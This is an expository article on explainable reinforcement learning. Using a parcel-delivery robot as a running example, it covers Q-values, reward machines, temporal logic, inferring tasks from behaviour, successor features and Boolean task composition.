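# Explaining a learned policy: readable tasks, reasons for actions, and what people understand

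## What a learned policy is and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have applied it to board games, traffic lights, heating systems and robots. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. In most modern systems a neural network represents the policy, and nobody can work out the rule by reading the network's numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain such policies in a way people can follow and check.

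The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, the information it acts on, such as a robot's position and whether it is holding anything. It takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and gives a reward $r$, a single number that may be negative. The rewards define the task. The return is the total of all rewards from now on. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 1$ means no discounting.

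A policy $\pi$ either names one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, or gives every action a probability, $\pi(a|s)$. Its Q-value is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

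### A robot with a parcel

A robot holding a parcel has to reach a desk. One route takes four steps and crosses a mud tile, and the other takes six steps and is dry. The robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and a penalty of 1 for each step, with no discounting. Crossing the mud adds a penalty of 3 in the first task and 1 in the second.

| | Muddy route | Dry route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
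| First task (mud costs 3) | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 | dry |
| Second task (mud costs 1) | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | muddy |

The muddy route is worth 6 minus the penalty for mud, and the dry route is always worth 4, so the muddy route is better when the penalty is below 2 and the dry route is better when it is above 2.

Suppose we train a network on the first task by Q-learning, a common method. After each step, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Repeated updates carry the penalty for mud back, tile by tile, to the fork where the routes part, combining it with the penalties for each step and the reward for delivery. The network outputs 3 for one turning and 4 for the other, with no record of how much each reward or penalty contributed to either number.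 Some networks output only probabilities for the actions, so they don't provide even these values to compare.

A policy that gives no reasons for its actions may still contain something like reasons. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and that had no built-in planning procedure. The researchers probed the network for concepts a planner would need, watched plans form from them, and found that altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour. The agent was therefore acting on something that deserves to be called a plan, but finding it took a laboratory study of one network on one game.

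### What the sequence adds

A lot of work on explaining machine learning started with classifiers, which take in a picture and output a label. With a classifier, one can at least hope to point to the part of the picture that mattered. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, point out that a classifier's output depends only on its input, whereas an agent's earlier decisions affect its later ones, and an explanation has to connect the present action to future ones.

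At the fork, the parcel robot stands on the same tile in both tasks, with the same parcel and the same mud ahead, but it turns one way in the first task and the other way in the second. Highlighting the mud in its camera image would be reasonable both times, but it wouldn't explain either turn. The next reward doesn't explain them either. If the mud is a few tiles away, the reward for the first step is -1 whichever way the robot goes. A later penalty explains which way it turns, even though that penalty never occurs in the first task because the robot goes around the mud.

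A Q-value combines expected future rewards into one number. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone choosing between two paths, with a discount factor of 0.95. The upward path has a Q-value of 3.26 and leads to a single treasure chest worth 4 points, discounted over four steps ($4 \times 0.95^4 = 3.26$). The downward path has a Q-value of 3.52 and leads to four coins in a row, worth 1 point each ($0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52$). Before discounting, both paths are worth 4 points. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner, but this can't be worked out from the two Q-values because, as Towers and colleagues note, the expected rewards can't be recovered from their sum.

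### What to explain, and how

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what their methods explain and how they explain it. The methods explain a single action, a stretch of behaviour or the whole policy.

For the parcel robot, these are quite different requests. Someone who asks why it turned away from the mud just now wants to hear that the dry route was worth 4 and the muddy one 3. Someone who asks why it took six steps to reach a desk four steps away is asking about the whole trip, and a good answer would identify the fork as the one decision that mattered, since after it the robot only had to keep going. Someone who asks what the robot does about mud in general wants a rule. In the first task, the rule would be that the robot goes around a mud tile if the detour adds fewer than three steps. Of the three answers, only the rule can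 be used to predict what the robot will do on a floor plan where no one has watched it yet.

Research is very uneven across the three. Saulières counts 176 works on whole policies, roughly half as many on single actions and just 13 on sequences, with some works in more than one group. The small number on sequences is odd, since sequences set these problems apart from classification. The survey covers papers up to 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since. Researchers have no agreed way of dividing the field. An older scheme by Puiutta and Veith, which Saulières describes, has only "local" explanations of an action and "global" explanations of a policy, with no obvious place for a sequence.

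The basic choice is between making a policy readable by design and explaining it afterwards. A readable policy might be a short list of rules or a small decision tree that the robot follows, so anyone who wants to know why it turned can look up the rule or branch that applied. The alternative is to keep the network as the policy and add an explanation, such as a comparison of Q-values, a set of informative video clips, or a surrogate, which is a readable model that imitates the network. Among works that aim at a readable policy, Saulières finds 54 that learn one directly and 34 that build a surrogate. The same choice applies to the task. Its rewards can be readable from the start, for instance in a reward machine, which assigns rewards according to which events have happened and in what order.

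Explaining a policy after training lets engineers keep whichever network performs best, but the explanation is separate from the network and can be wrong about it. A readable policy avoids this particular problem because people read the same policy that picks the actions.

### Faithful is not the same as understood

People may still misread an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. Understanding is separate from both, and means that the person now has a correct mental model of the agent. The natural way to check this is to test whether they can predict what the agent will do.

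*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gives an example of an exact description that people did not understand. Signal temporal logic is a notation for stating precisely which conditions must hold at which times, and researchers often call it interpretable. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people. They then showed 62 participants the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a specification for the blue team's plans, and asked whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

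People did not do significantly better with indented English text or decision trees than with raw formulas. They were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These results call for some caution because the study used constraints on plans rather than learned policies, and 49 of the 62 participants were not familiar with formal methods. However, familiarity helped only modestly (a correlation of 0.28 with the score).

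The opposite case comes from Frogger, an arcade game about getting a frog across a road and a river. Ehsan and colleagues had people play it and explain each move aloud while the game paused for ten seconds. They then trained networks to turn a game position and a move into a remark a player might make, and used these networks to comment on the moves of an artificial player. One network saw only the area around the frog, and another saw the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first produced a remark about cars to the left and in front, and the second produced one about being nearer the centre, with more time to react. Both remarks sound sensible, but neither network had access to the values by which the artificial player chose its moves. Ehsan and colleagues say that such rationales need not reveal the true decision process, because they wanted quick explanations that non-experts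 could follow.

Participants rated the remarks for qualities such as human-likeness and understandability, and said which they preferred, but they did not have to predict the frog's next move. So the study shows that people can find an explanation convincing when nothing ties it to the agent's decision process, but not that they understood the agent.

A false explanation can lead to correct predictions, at least for a while. Suppose someone tells a colleague that the parcel robot avoids mud to keep its wheels clean. Throughout the first task, she predicts the dry route and is right every time. Then the cost of mud drops to 1, and she predicts the dry route again, but the robot drives through the mud. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge uses software to predict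 reoffending and mistakes the software's stated reasons for its real ones.

Neither property is easy to establish. Faithfulness has no direct test because the decision process can't be observed directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by model or task. That paper is about language models, but the difficulty seems just as real for a network that steers a robot. Researchers can at least test understanding with user studies, but Saulières found them in only 55 of 238 papers.

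### Who is asking

How much an explanation should contain depends on who wants it and why. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. They note that a naive user does not need the same understanding of a robot as the engineer who repairs it. The standard therefore sets separate levels of transparency for different groups of people. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents the adopted version.

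Developers use explanations to look for faults. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, selecting input features and improving training data among these uses. When the parcel robot takes the dry route, a developer will want to know whether the 4 and the 3 are made up of the right parts. If the network has overestimated the penalty for mud at 5, the robot still makes the right turn here but will take needlessly long detours in the next building. Developers have time and can read numbers, so faithfulness matters more to them than ease of understanding.

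An operator has to decide, possibly soon, whether to step in. The draft standard's levels for users start with a manual and go up to a robot that can answer "why did you just do that?" and then "what would you do if…?". However, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail could delay operators' own decisions at a critical moment. In a fictional example, Winfield and colleagues require neither kind of answer from a hospital cleaning robot, because it has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

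Bystanders did not ask for the robot, but under the draft standard they should be able to tell that it is a machine and find out what data it records about them. Someone in the corridor mostly needs to know which way the parcel robot is about to turn, not how much weight it gives to mud. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recalls a delivery robot that hesitated and then drove under police tape into a crime scene in 2022, confusing onlookers. In the paper's own field study, a remote-controlled robot got stuck on purpose and showed what it was unsure about on screens behind a pair of peepholes. In the first days, most people walked past without paying it much attention. Adding a flagpole that waved at passers-by did not significantly increase engagement, so the researchers tried a beep. An explanation that people have to stop and read will not reach many of them on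 a pavement.

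## Writing the task in a form people can read

People who can read a robot's task can predict much of what the robot will do, even if its policy is a neural network. Designers have to specify the task before training starts, so they can often choose a readable form for it. Three common forms are a weighted sum of reward features, a reward machine and a temporal logic formula.

The parcel robot's task is a weighted sum. Its reward features are deliveries, steps and mud crossings, with weights of 10, −1 and −3 in the first task. Without discounting, the return for a trip is

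$$10 \times \text{deliveries} - 1 \times \text{steps} - 3 \times \text{mud crossings}$$

Anyone can see from the weights that crossing a mud tile is as bad as taking three extra steps. To write the second task, the designer just changes the −3 to −1.

A sum of feature totals doesn't capture the order of events. Suppose the robot now starts with no parcel and has to collect one from a shelf before going to the desk. If the features only count visits to the shelf and the desk, the robot earns the same reward for going to the desk first as for going to the shelf first. The designer could add a feature for arriving at the desk with a parcel, but that requires a record of whether the robot has one, and a task with ten stages needs a longer record.

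### Reward machines

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keep this record. A reward machine is always in one of a finite number of machine states, each standing for a stage of the task. Events can move it to another machine state and earn the agent a reward.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward machine by its set of machine states $U$, a set of events $P$ and two functions. The transition function $\delta^u(u, L)$ gives the next machine state from the current one, $u$, and the set $L$ of events that have just happened. The reward function $\delta^r(u, u')$ gives the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. One machine state is the start, another marks success, and a third marks failures that the agent can't undo, such as falling down the stairs.

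Leaving out failures, the machine for "collect the parcel, then deliver it" looks like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel yet | parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| No parcel yet | anything else | No parcel yet | 0 |
| Carrying | desk | Delivered | 10 |
| Carrying | anything else | Carrying | 0 |

If the robot reaches the desk without a parcel, the machine stays in the same state and the robot gets no reward. The robot chooses actions based on both its position and the machine state, so at the same junction it can turn towards the shelf early on and towards the desk later.

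Some versions attach rewards to events as well as to changes of machine state. The designer can then subtract 1 for every step and 3 for every mud tile, so a machine can express any weighted sum of events as well as rewards that depend on their order. A weighted sum is still better for measured quantities, such as litres of fuel, because a machine has only a finite list of events.

### Temporal logic

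A formula of temporal logic is either true or false of a whole run. "Eventually $p$", written $\mathbf{F}\,p$, means that $p$ holds now or at some later step. "Always $p$", written $\mathbf{G}\,p$, means that $p$ holds now and at every later step. The parcel task becomes

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{parcel} \land \mathbf{F}\,\text{desk})$$

In words, the robot eventually picks up the parcel, and from that point on it eventually reaches the desk. The nesting matters because the similar formula $\mathbf{F}\,\text{parcel} \land \mathbf{F}\,\text{desk}$ is also true if the robot visits the desk first. Adding $\land\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{mud}$ forbids mud altogether. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, build their test tasks from these patterns: visit some items in any order, visit others in sequence and always avoid certain ones.

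Since a formula is only true or false, it can forbid mud but can't make a mud tile count as much as three steps. It also can't pick out runs with an even number of deliveries, whereas a reward machine with two alternating states can reward every second delivery. A formula can, however, require the robot to keep returning to its charger forever, as $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{charger}$ does. A reward machine can reward each visit, but the reward at any step can't depend on whether the visits will go on forever.

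For finite runs, software can translate any such formula into a machine, though the machine may be far larger than the formula. For example, the formula for visiting ten rooms in any order is ten short "eventually" clauses joined by "and", but the machine needs 1,024 states, one for each possible set of rooms visited so far.

### Where the words come from

A labelling function turns each step, meaning the old state, the action and the new state, into a set of named events. It is needed because cameras and position sensors don't output words like "mud". In Office World, a 12-by-9 grid that researchers often use for these methods, stepping onto a cell with a coffee machine produces the event "coffee".

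Inaccurate labels make a written task a poor guide to what the robot will do. Suppose the parcel robot's labelling function is an image classifier that outputs "mud" for any dark patch of floor. The robot will then detour around dark doormats, and nobody could predict this from the written task, which is the same as for a robot with a perfect classifier.

Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt. Parac and colleagues imagine one that detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when there is one and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there isn't. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so the other 106 produce enough false alarms that a detection is right only about 65% of the time. The agent therefore has to keep a probability for each machine state. But if it walks into a wall and stays on the same cell for two more steps, the probability it assigns to having the coffee rises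 from 65% to 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) object that someone has to write a labelling function for every environment and task. Their machines instead use conditions on the raw values, such as "$x$ is at least 5 and below 6". This avoids labelling errors, but readers need a floor plan to see that the condition describes an office. With camera images, the conditions would be about pixels, and few people could read them.

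### Learning a machine from traces

If nobody has written the machine, software can learn it from experience. Parac and colleagues build on a 2021 method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. The agent explores, and the software records the events of each episode in order, leaving out steps with no events and immediate repeats. This record is a trace.
2. The software marks each trace as a success, a dead end or incomplete.
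3. A solver searches for the smallest machine that ends in the success state on every successful trace, in the failure state on every dead end, and in neither on incomplete traces.
4. The agent trains with this machine until a trace contradicts it. The software adds that trace to the examples, and the solver searches again.

Suppose the parcel robot's first successful trace is "parcel, desk". The smallest machine that fits this trace ignores the parcel and goes straight from the start to success when the robot reaches the desk. Later the robot reaches the desk with no parcel and nothing happens. The machine counts this as a success, so it is wrong. A machine that goes to success on "parcel" alone is wrong too, because the robot had not finished when it picked up the parcel. The solver has to add a state between the start and success, which gives the machine in the table.

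The method can learn that a step is necessary only if some traces show the agent failing because it skipped that step. Parac and colleagues describe a version of the coffee task in which the agent can only get into the office after visiting the coffee machine. No trace shows the agent in the office without coffee, so the method learns only "go to the office". The learned machine fits every trace but leaves out a necessary step, which could be a serious omission for a user.

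When labels are noisy, a machine that fits every trace also fits the sensor's mistakes. Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, uses the label probabilities to sample ten possible versions of each noisy trace. It then searches for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of likely traces it fits.

They tested Prob-IRM on three Office World tasks and three in Water World, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. The sensor for the first event a task required was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM solved the tasks at every accuracy level, except that its results on the hardest Office World task, visiting four places in sequence, got worse at 80%. An older method that ignores noise did much worse when the sensor was noisy. When all sensors were 80% accurate, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four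 and dropped drastically at five.

When several sensors were noisy in the coffee task, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct handwritten one. The learned machine was slower to mark the task as finished, which made false alarms less harmful. This is good for training, but it means the machine that works best is not always the most accurate description of the task.

Long tasks also make machines too large to learn or read. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) reduces their size by using first-order logic, which can express "all" and "any". A first-order machine needs a single transition for "visit all yellow checkpoints", while an ordinary machine has to list the orders in which the agent might visit them.

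Ardon and colleagues compared the two on a grid with coloured checkpoints. Both methods learned the right machine for visiting two yellow checkpoints and then the goal, but agents with the first-order machine learned the task considerably faster. The two performed about the same on a lava-avoidance task, for which their machines had the same number of states. On the longest task (any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal), the ordinary method, which would have needed two more states and twice as many transitions, ran out of time. The machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also worked on grids with four and six, where reusing it and its policies sped up training significantly.

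The shorter machine doesn't show which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited. The software still has to record them, which it does in a separate list, so anyone who wants to know where the agent will go next needs to see that list as well.

Dewidar and Umili go further and learn the labels and the machine together, using neural networks trained on rewards. Their agents saw either coordinates or 64-by-64-pixel images, and generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which keeps its memory in unlabelled numbers. The researchers gave the software the correct number of labels, five, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made almost no difference to the rewards, so good performance doesn't show that the machine is short enough to read.

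### Recovering the task from behaviour

Sometimes the rewards are unknown, for instance because the robot's supplier won't disclose them. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers reward machines using only the agent's policy and the labels.

They start with the probability of each action at every position after every possible history of events up to some length. If the agent acts differently at the same position after two histories, the histories must have led to different machine states, because the policy depends only on position and machine state. At a junction, for example, the parcel robot turns left if nothing has happened yet and right after "parcel", so the task must have at least two stages. A solver then looks for a machine with one state,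 then two, and so on, until it finds one that puts the two histories in every such pair in different states. Finally, a standard method finds rewards that would make the observed policy the best one.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S| \times u_{\max}^2$ are always enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid, with four machine states, this bound is 256, but histories of length 6 were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, identical except for the numbering of their states. In a task of stacking three blocks in a given series of arrangements, it found two, which again differed only in numbering.

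Another stacking task went less well. The robot had to make arrangement *a* and then *b* without passing through a forbidden arrangement, *d*. Success earned a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while passing through *d* earned 0.2 once and then nothing more. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved blocks at random and behaved the same way whether it had succeeded or failed. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted the policy, but so did a three-state machine, which has to use the same state for success and failure. Because the method selects the smallest machine, it would give a user the three-state one.

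Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the labels too, so the solver has to work out both the machine and which cells count as the same event. This leaves far more possibilities. On a 16-cell warehouse grid, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of length 3, more than 150,000 combinations of machine and labels fitted.

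To narrow down the candidates, the software looks for pairs of longer histories on which about half of them disagree, and checks what the agent's policy does after each history. When the software compared 100 candidates at a time, only the correct answer remained in all 15 trials by the time the histories reached length 12. It remained in 12 versions that differed only in naming. Choosing pairs at random made no progress even by length 20.

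On the patrol task, the same approach cut 1,152 candidates to 36 in 96.6% of 30 trials. As before, the remaining candidates were all the correct answer under different names. Random choice left 378 candidates on average. The targeted search needed about 0.15 GB of memory for its pairs of histories, compared with 25 GB for an exhaustive search.

The labels in the answer only identify groups of cells. A user would learn that the robot goes to group 2 and then group 3 while avoiding group 4, and someone who knows the warehouse would have to name those groups "pickup", "drop-off" and "danger". In both papers, Shehab and colleagues also assume that the agent is optimal, with some built-in randomness, and that its exact action probabilities are available. A real user would have only a limited number of recordings of an imperfect robot.

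### Telling a user "this is the agent's task"

Two machines can differ in the names of their states, or in ways that can never affect the rewards, without causing problems for a user. Krug and Neider's method, which learns from rewards, found a machine that lacked only the true machine's final state for a task of visiting two offices and returning to the start. The episode ends at that state, so the two machines give the same rewards on every possible run. On a continuous version of the map, though, some learned boundaries were slightly off, for example 4.9999498 instead of 5, so the learned and true machines were not equivalent.

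Other differences matter as soon as the surroundings change. Someone who watches the parcel robot take the dry route can conclude only that the penalty for crossing the mud is more than 2, because weights of −3 and −10 both produce that route. A user who is told that the penalty is 3 will expect the robot to drive through the mud when the detour adds five steps, but if the true penalty is 10, the robot will take the detour. Leaving the coffee machine out of the learned task would cause a similar surprise if the office got a second door.

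It would be more careful to say that the robot behaves as if this were its task, and to list any situations in which other tasks that fit would lead to different behaviour. The search for pairs of histories on which candidates disagree could help find these situations. Even this statement assumes that training went well. If the robot avoids a corridor because of a fault in training, a method that assumes optimal behaviour will treat avoiding the corridor as part of the task. People who guess an agent's goal by watching it can make the same mistake.

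It is also unclear how well people can read these machines. Krug and Neider write that a learned machine gives the user a step-by-step explanation of the task, and Dewidar and Umili call their approach "far more explainable" than ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Neither pair tested this on people, and neither did Parac, Ardon, Shehab or their colleagues. A machine with three states and plain labels is probably easy to follow. But participants in Siu and colleagues' study did no better than chance at judging formal specifications, so we can't assume that people will understand a machine just because it is written formally.

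## Describing how tasks are related

When a robot gets a new task that resembles an old one, its users want to know which of their old expectations still hold. Hearing that the new task is the old one with a smaller penalty for mud helps them far more than hearing that the two tasks are similar. How the designer wrote the tasks mostly determines whether anyone can describe the relation this precisely.

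### Same features, different weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that share an environment and a list of reward features but give the features different weights. Let $\phi_t$ list how many times each event happens at step $t$, and let $\mathbf{w}$ list the weights. The reward is the weighted sum $r_t = \phi_t \cdot \mathbf{w}$. Putting this into the definition of the Q-value gives

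$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \phi_{t+k} \cdot \mathbf{w}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \phi_{t+k}\right] \cdot \mathbf{w} = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

where the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$. The weights stay the same throughout, so they come out of the sum. What remains, $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the list of feature counts, meaning how much of each event to expect from now on under the policy. Barreto and colleagues call these successor features. An agent can learn them in the same way as Q-values, by adding the events of the current step to the discounted counts for the next one.

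At the fork, the parcel robot's feature counts and values are as follows:

| | Deliveries | Steps | Mud crossings | Value with weights (10, −1, −3) | Value with weights (10, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy route | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Dry route | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The two tasks differ in one weight, and each route has the same counts in both. A route's value therefore changes by $\psi \cdot (\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}})$ between the old task and the new one, which here is an increase of 2 for each mud crossing. This is true on any floor plan.

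A robot that has stored its feature counts can use the new weights immediately. It recalculates the value of each turning and takes the better one. If it has stored counts for several policies, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact counts, choosing actions this way is at least as good as following any one of the stored policies. They tested this in a four-room maze with three classes of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Agents with feature counts had more than twice the average return of an older method for reusing policies, which had about twice the return of plain Q-learning.

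This relation has two limits. If someone builds a wall across the dry route, the weights stay the same but the counts change, so the agent has to relearn the counts. The second limit is that the features need to be meaningful. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward fits their equation, since the reward itself can serve as a feature, but then describing a task by its features only restates its reward. In the maze, some agents learned their own features from the first 20 tasks and seemed to reach good performance sooner than agents with the exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave more frequent feedback. Such features help training but are hard to name or count.

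### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

People often describe a new task by combining old ones, as in "deliver to a desk that is on both lists". Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, define such combinations exactly for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. They assume that:

- all the tasks have the same states, actions and dynamics;
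- the dynamics are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result;
- the rewards differ between tasks only at the goals;
- each goal has one of two rewards, a high one if the task wants it and a low one if not.

There is no discounting. Under these assumptions, the set of desired goals fully describes a task. The algebra combines policies for old tasks into the best policy for a new one, but it can't describe any task that a weighted sum with a feature for each goal couldn't.

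Ordinary Q-values for two tasks aren't enough to work out how to do both at once. Suppose the parcel robot can deliver to four desks, $g_1$ to $g_4$. Task A is to deliver to $g_2$ or $g_3$, and task B is to deliver to $g_1$ or $g_2$, so only a delivery to $g_2$ satisfies "A and B". If $g_3$ and $g_1$ are closer than $g_2$, the robot's Q-values for A describe how to reach $g_3$ and its Q-values for B describe how to reach $g_1$, so neither set describes how to reach $g_2$.

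Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore add the goal to the value function. The extended value $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$ is the return for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then heading for goal $g$ as well as possible, with a large penalty for ending at any other goal. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest value for any goal. The combinations are

$$\bar{Q}_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B) \qquad \bar{Q}_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B)$$

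$$\bar{Q}_{\text{not } A} = (\bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}}) - \bar{Q}_A$$

where "all" is the task that wants every goal and "none" is the task that wants no goal.

Suppose a wanted desk is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth 0, and each step subtracts 1. The table gives the extended value of the best action towards each desk from where the robot stands.

| Desk | Steps away | A: $\{g_2, g_3\}$ | B: $\{g_1, g_2\}$ | A and B | A or B | not A |
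|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 2 | −2 | 8 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| $g_2$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| $g_3$ | 3 | 7 | −3 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| $g_4$ | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 6 |

For "A and B", the highest value is 5, so the robot goes to $g_2$, although it would go to $g_3$ for A and to $g_1$ for B. For "A or B", it goes to $g_1$, the nearest of the three wanted desks. For "not A", the wanted desks are $g_1$ and $g_4$, and the robot again goes to $g_1$.

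No further learning is needed because the best way to a given desk is the same in every task. Each extended value is the penalty for getting there plus the reward at the end, and only the reward depends on the task. If the penalty is $-5$, the smaller of $-5 + 10$ and $-5 + 0$ is $-5$ plus the smaller reward. Taking the minimum of the values therefore has the same effect as taking the minimum of the rewards, and the same is true of the other two formulas.

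Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried this in a four-room maze with a goal in each room. After learning two tasks, "go to a top room" and "go to a left room", the agent could solve all 16 combinations. In a video game with objects of two shapes and three colours, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also collect objects that were blue or square but not both. With extended values, the agent needs more experience to learn the first tasks than it would with ordinary values.

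### Two value functions are enough

In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (June 2026), Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that the agent needs to learn even fewer tasks, just two. Each desk in the table has only two possible values. For $g_2$, the value is 5 if that desk is one of the task's goals and −5 if it isn't. The "all" task contains every higher value, and the "none" task contains every lower one. Once the agent has learned the value functions for these two tasks, it can assemble the values for any other task by looking up each desk's value in one of them.

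For "A and B", the software finds that the sets $\{g_2, g_3\}$ and $\{g_1, g_2\}$ share only $g_2$. It then copies the values for $g_2$ from "all" and the values for the other desks from "none", which gives the "A and B" column of the table.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof calculate that the original method learns $2 + \log_2 n$ value functions for $n$ goals, rounded up to a whole number. With 16 goals, the original method learns 6 and the new method learns 2. Each of the new method's two functions still has to cover all 16 goals, so learning gets harder as the number of goals grows. Nangue Tasse's group had noticed in an earlier paper that only two forms of value exist, but had not worked out how to simplify the combinations.

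The new method needed less training overall in experiments. In mazes with up to 16 rooms, it reached the best policy with fewer training iterations per value function. In the video game, the original method needed fewer iterations per function but took longer overall because it had more functions to train. These extra functions did not improve the final return, which was about the same for both methods.

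The proof relies on deterministic dynamics. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which chance matters. The agent makes one choice, and there is an action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action takes the agent to a random goal in its set and costs 0.5 divided by the square of the number of goals in the set. Reaching a wanted goal earns 1 and reaching any other goal earns nothing. With two goals, the expected returns are:

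| Wanted goals | Action for $\{g_1\}$ | Action for $\{g_2\}$ | Action for $\{g_1, g_2\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| $g_2$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| $g_1$ or $g_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The best action for "$g_1$ or $g_2$" differs from the best action for either goal alone. An agent that combines the extended values would avoid this action and earn 0.5 instead of 0.875, because half the time the action leads to a goal the agent isn't heading for, which carries the large penalty. Sixteen goals form 65,535 non-empty sets, each with a different best action, so no small collection of value functions can cover them all.

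This is a worst case. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made agents in the 16-goal maze sometimes slip in the wrong direction, both methods stayed close to the best possible return as long as slips were rare. As slips became more frequent, both methods fell further below the best possible return, and the original method fell more. When chance plays a part, "$g_1$ or $g_2$" still describes the task exactly, but someone who has watched the agent solve the two simpler tasks can no longer assume that it will act in the combined task as it did in one of them.

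### Adding order

The algebra covers which goals the agent should reach, but not in what order. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, add order by using a reward machine to keep track of the stage and a combination of skills to act in each stage. The method works like this:

1. The agent learns a skill for each labelled event, such as reaching the desk. It also learns to keep track of whether it has touched anything a task might forbid.
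2. Software translates a temporal logic formula into a reward machine.
3. A planner works out, from the machine alone, which transition out of each machine state is most valuable and which ones make success impossible.
4. In each machine state, the agent combines its skills with "and", "or" and "not" to bring about the best transition and avoid the impossible ones.

For "collect the parcel, then deliver it, and never touch mud", the resulting skill machine has two working stages. The robot first uses the skill "parcel and not mud", then "desk and not mud". It can't reuse an old skill for fetching parcels, because that skill might cut through the mud.

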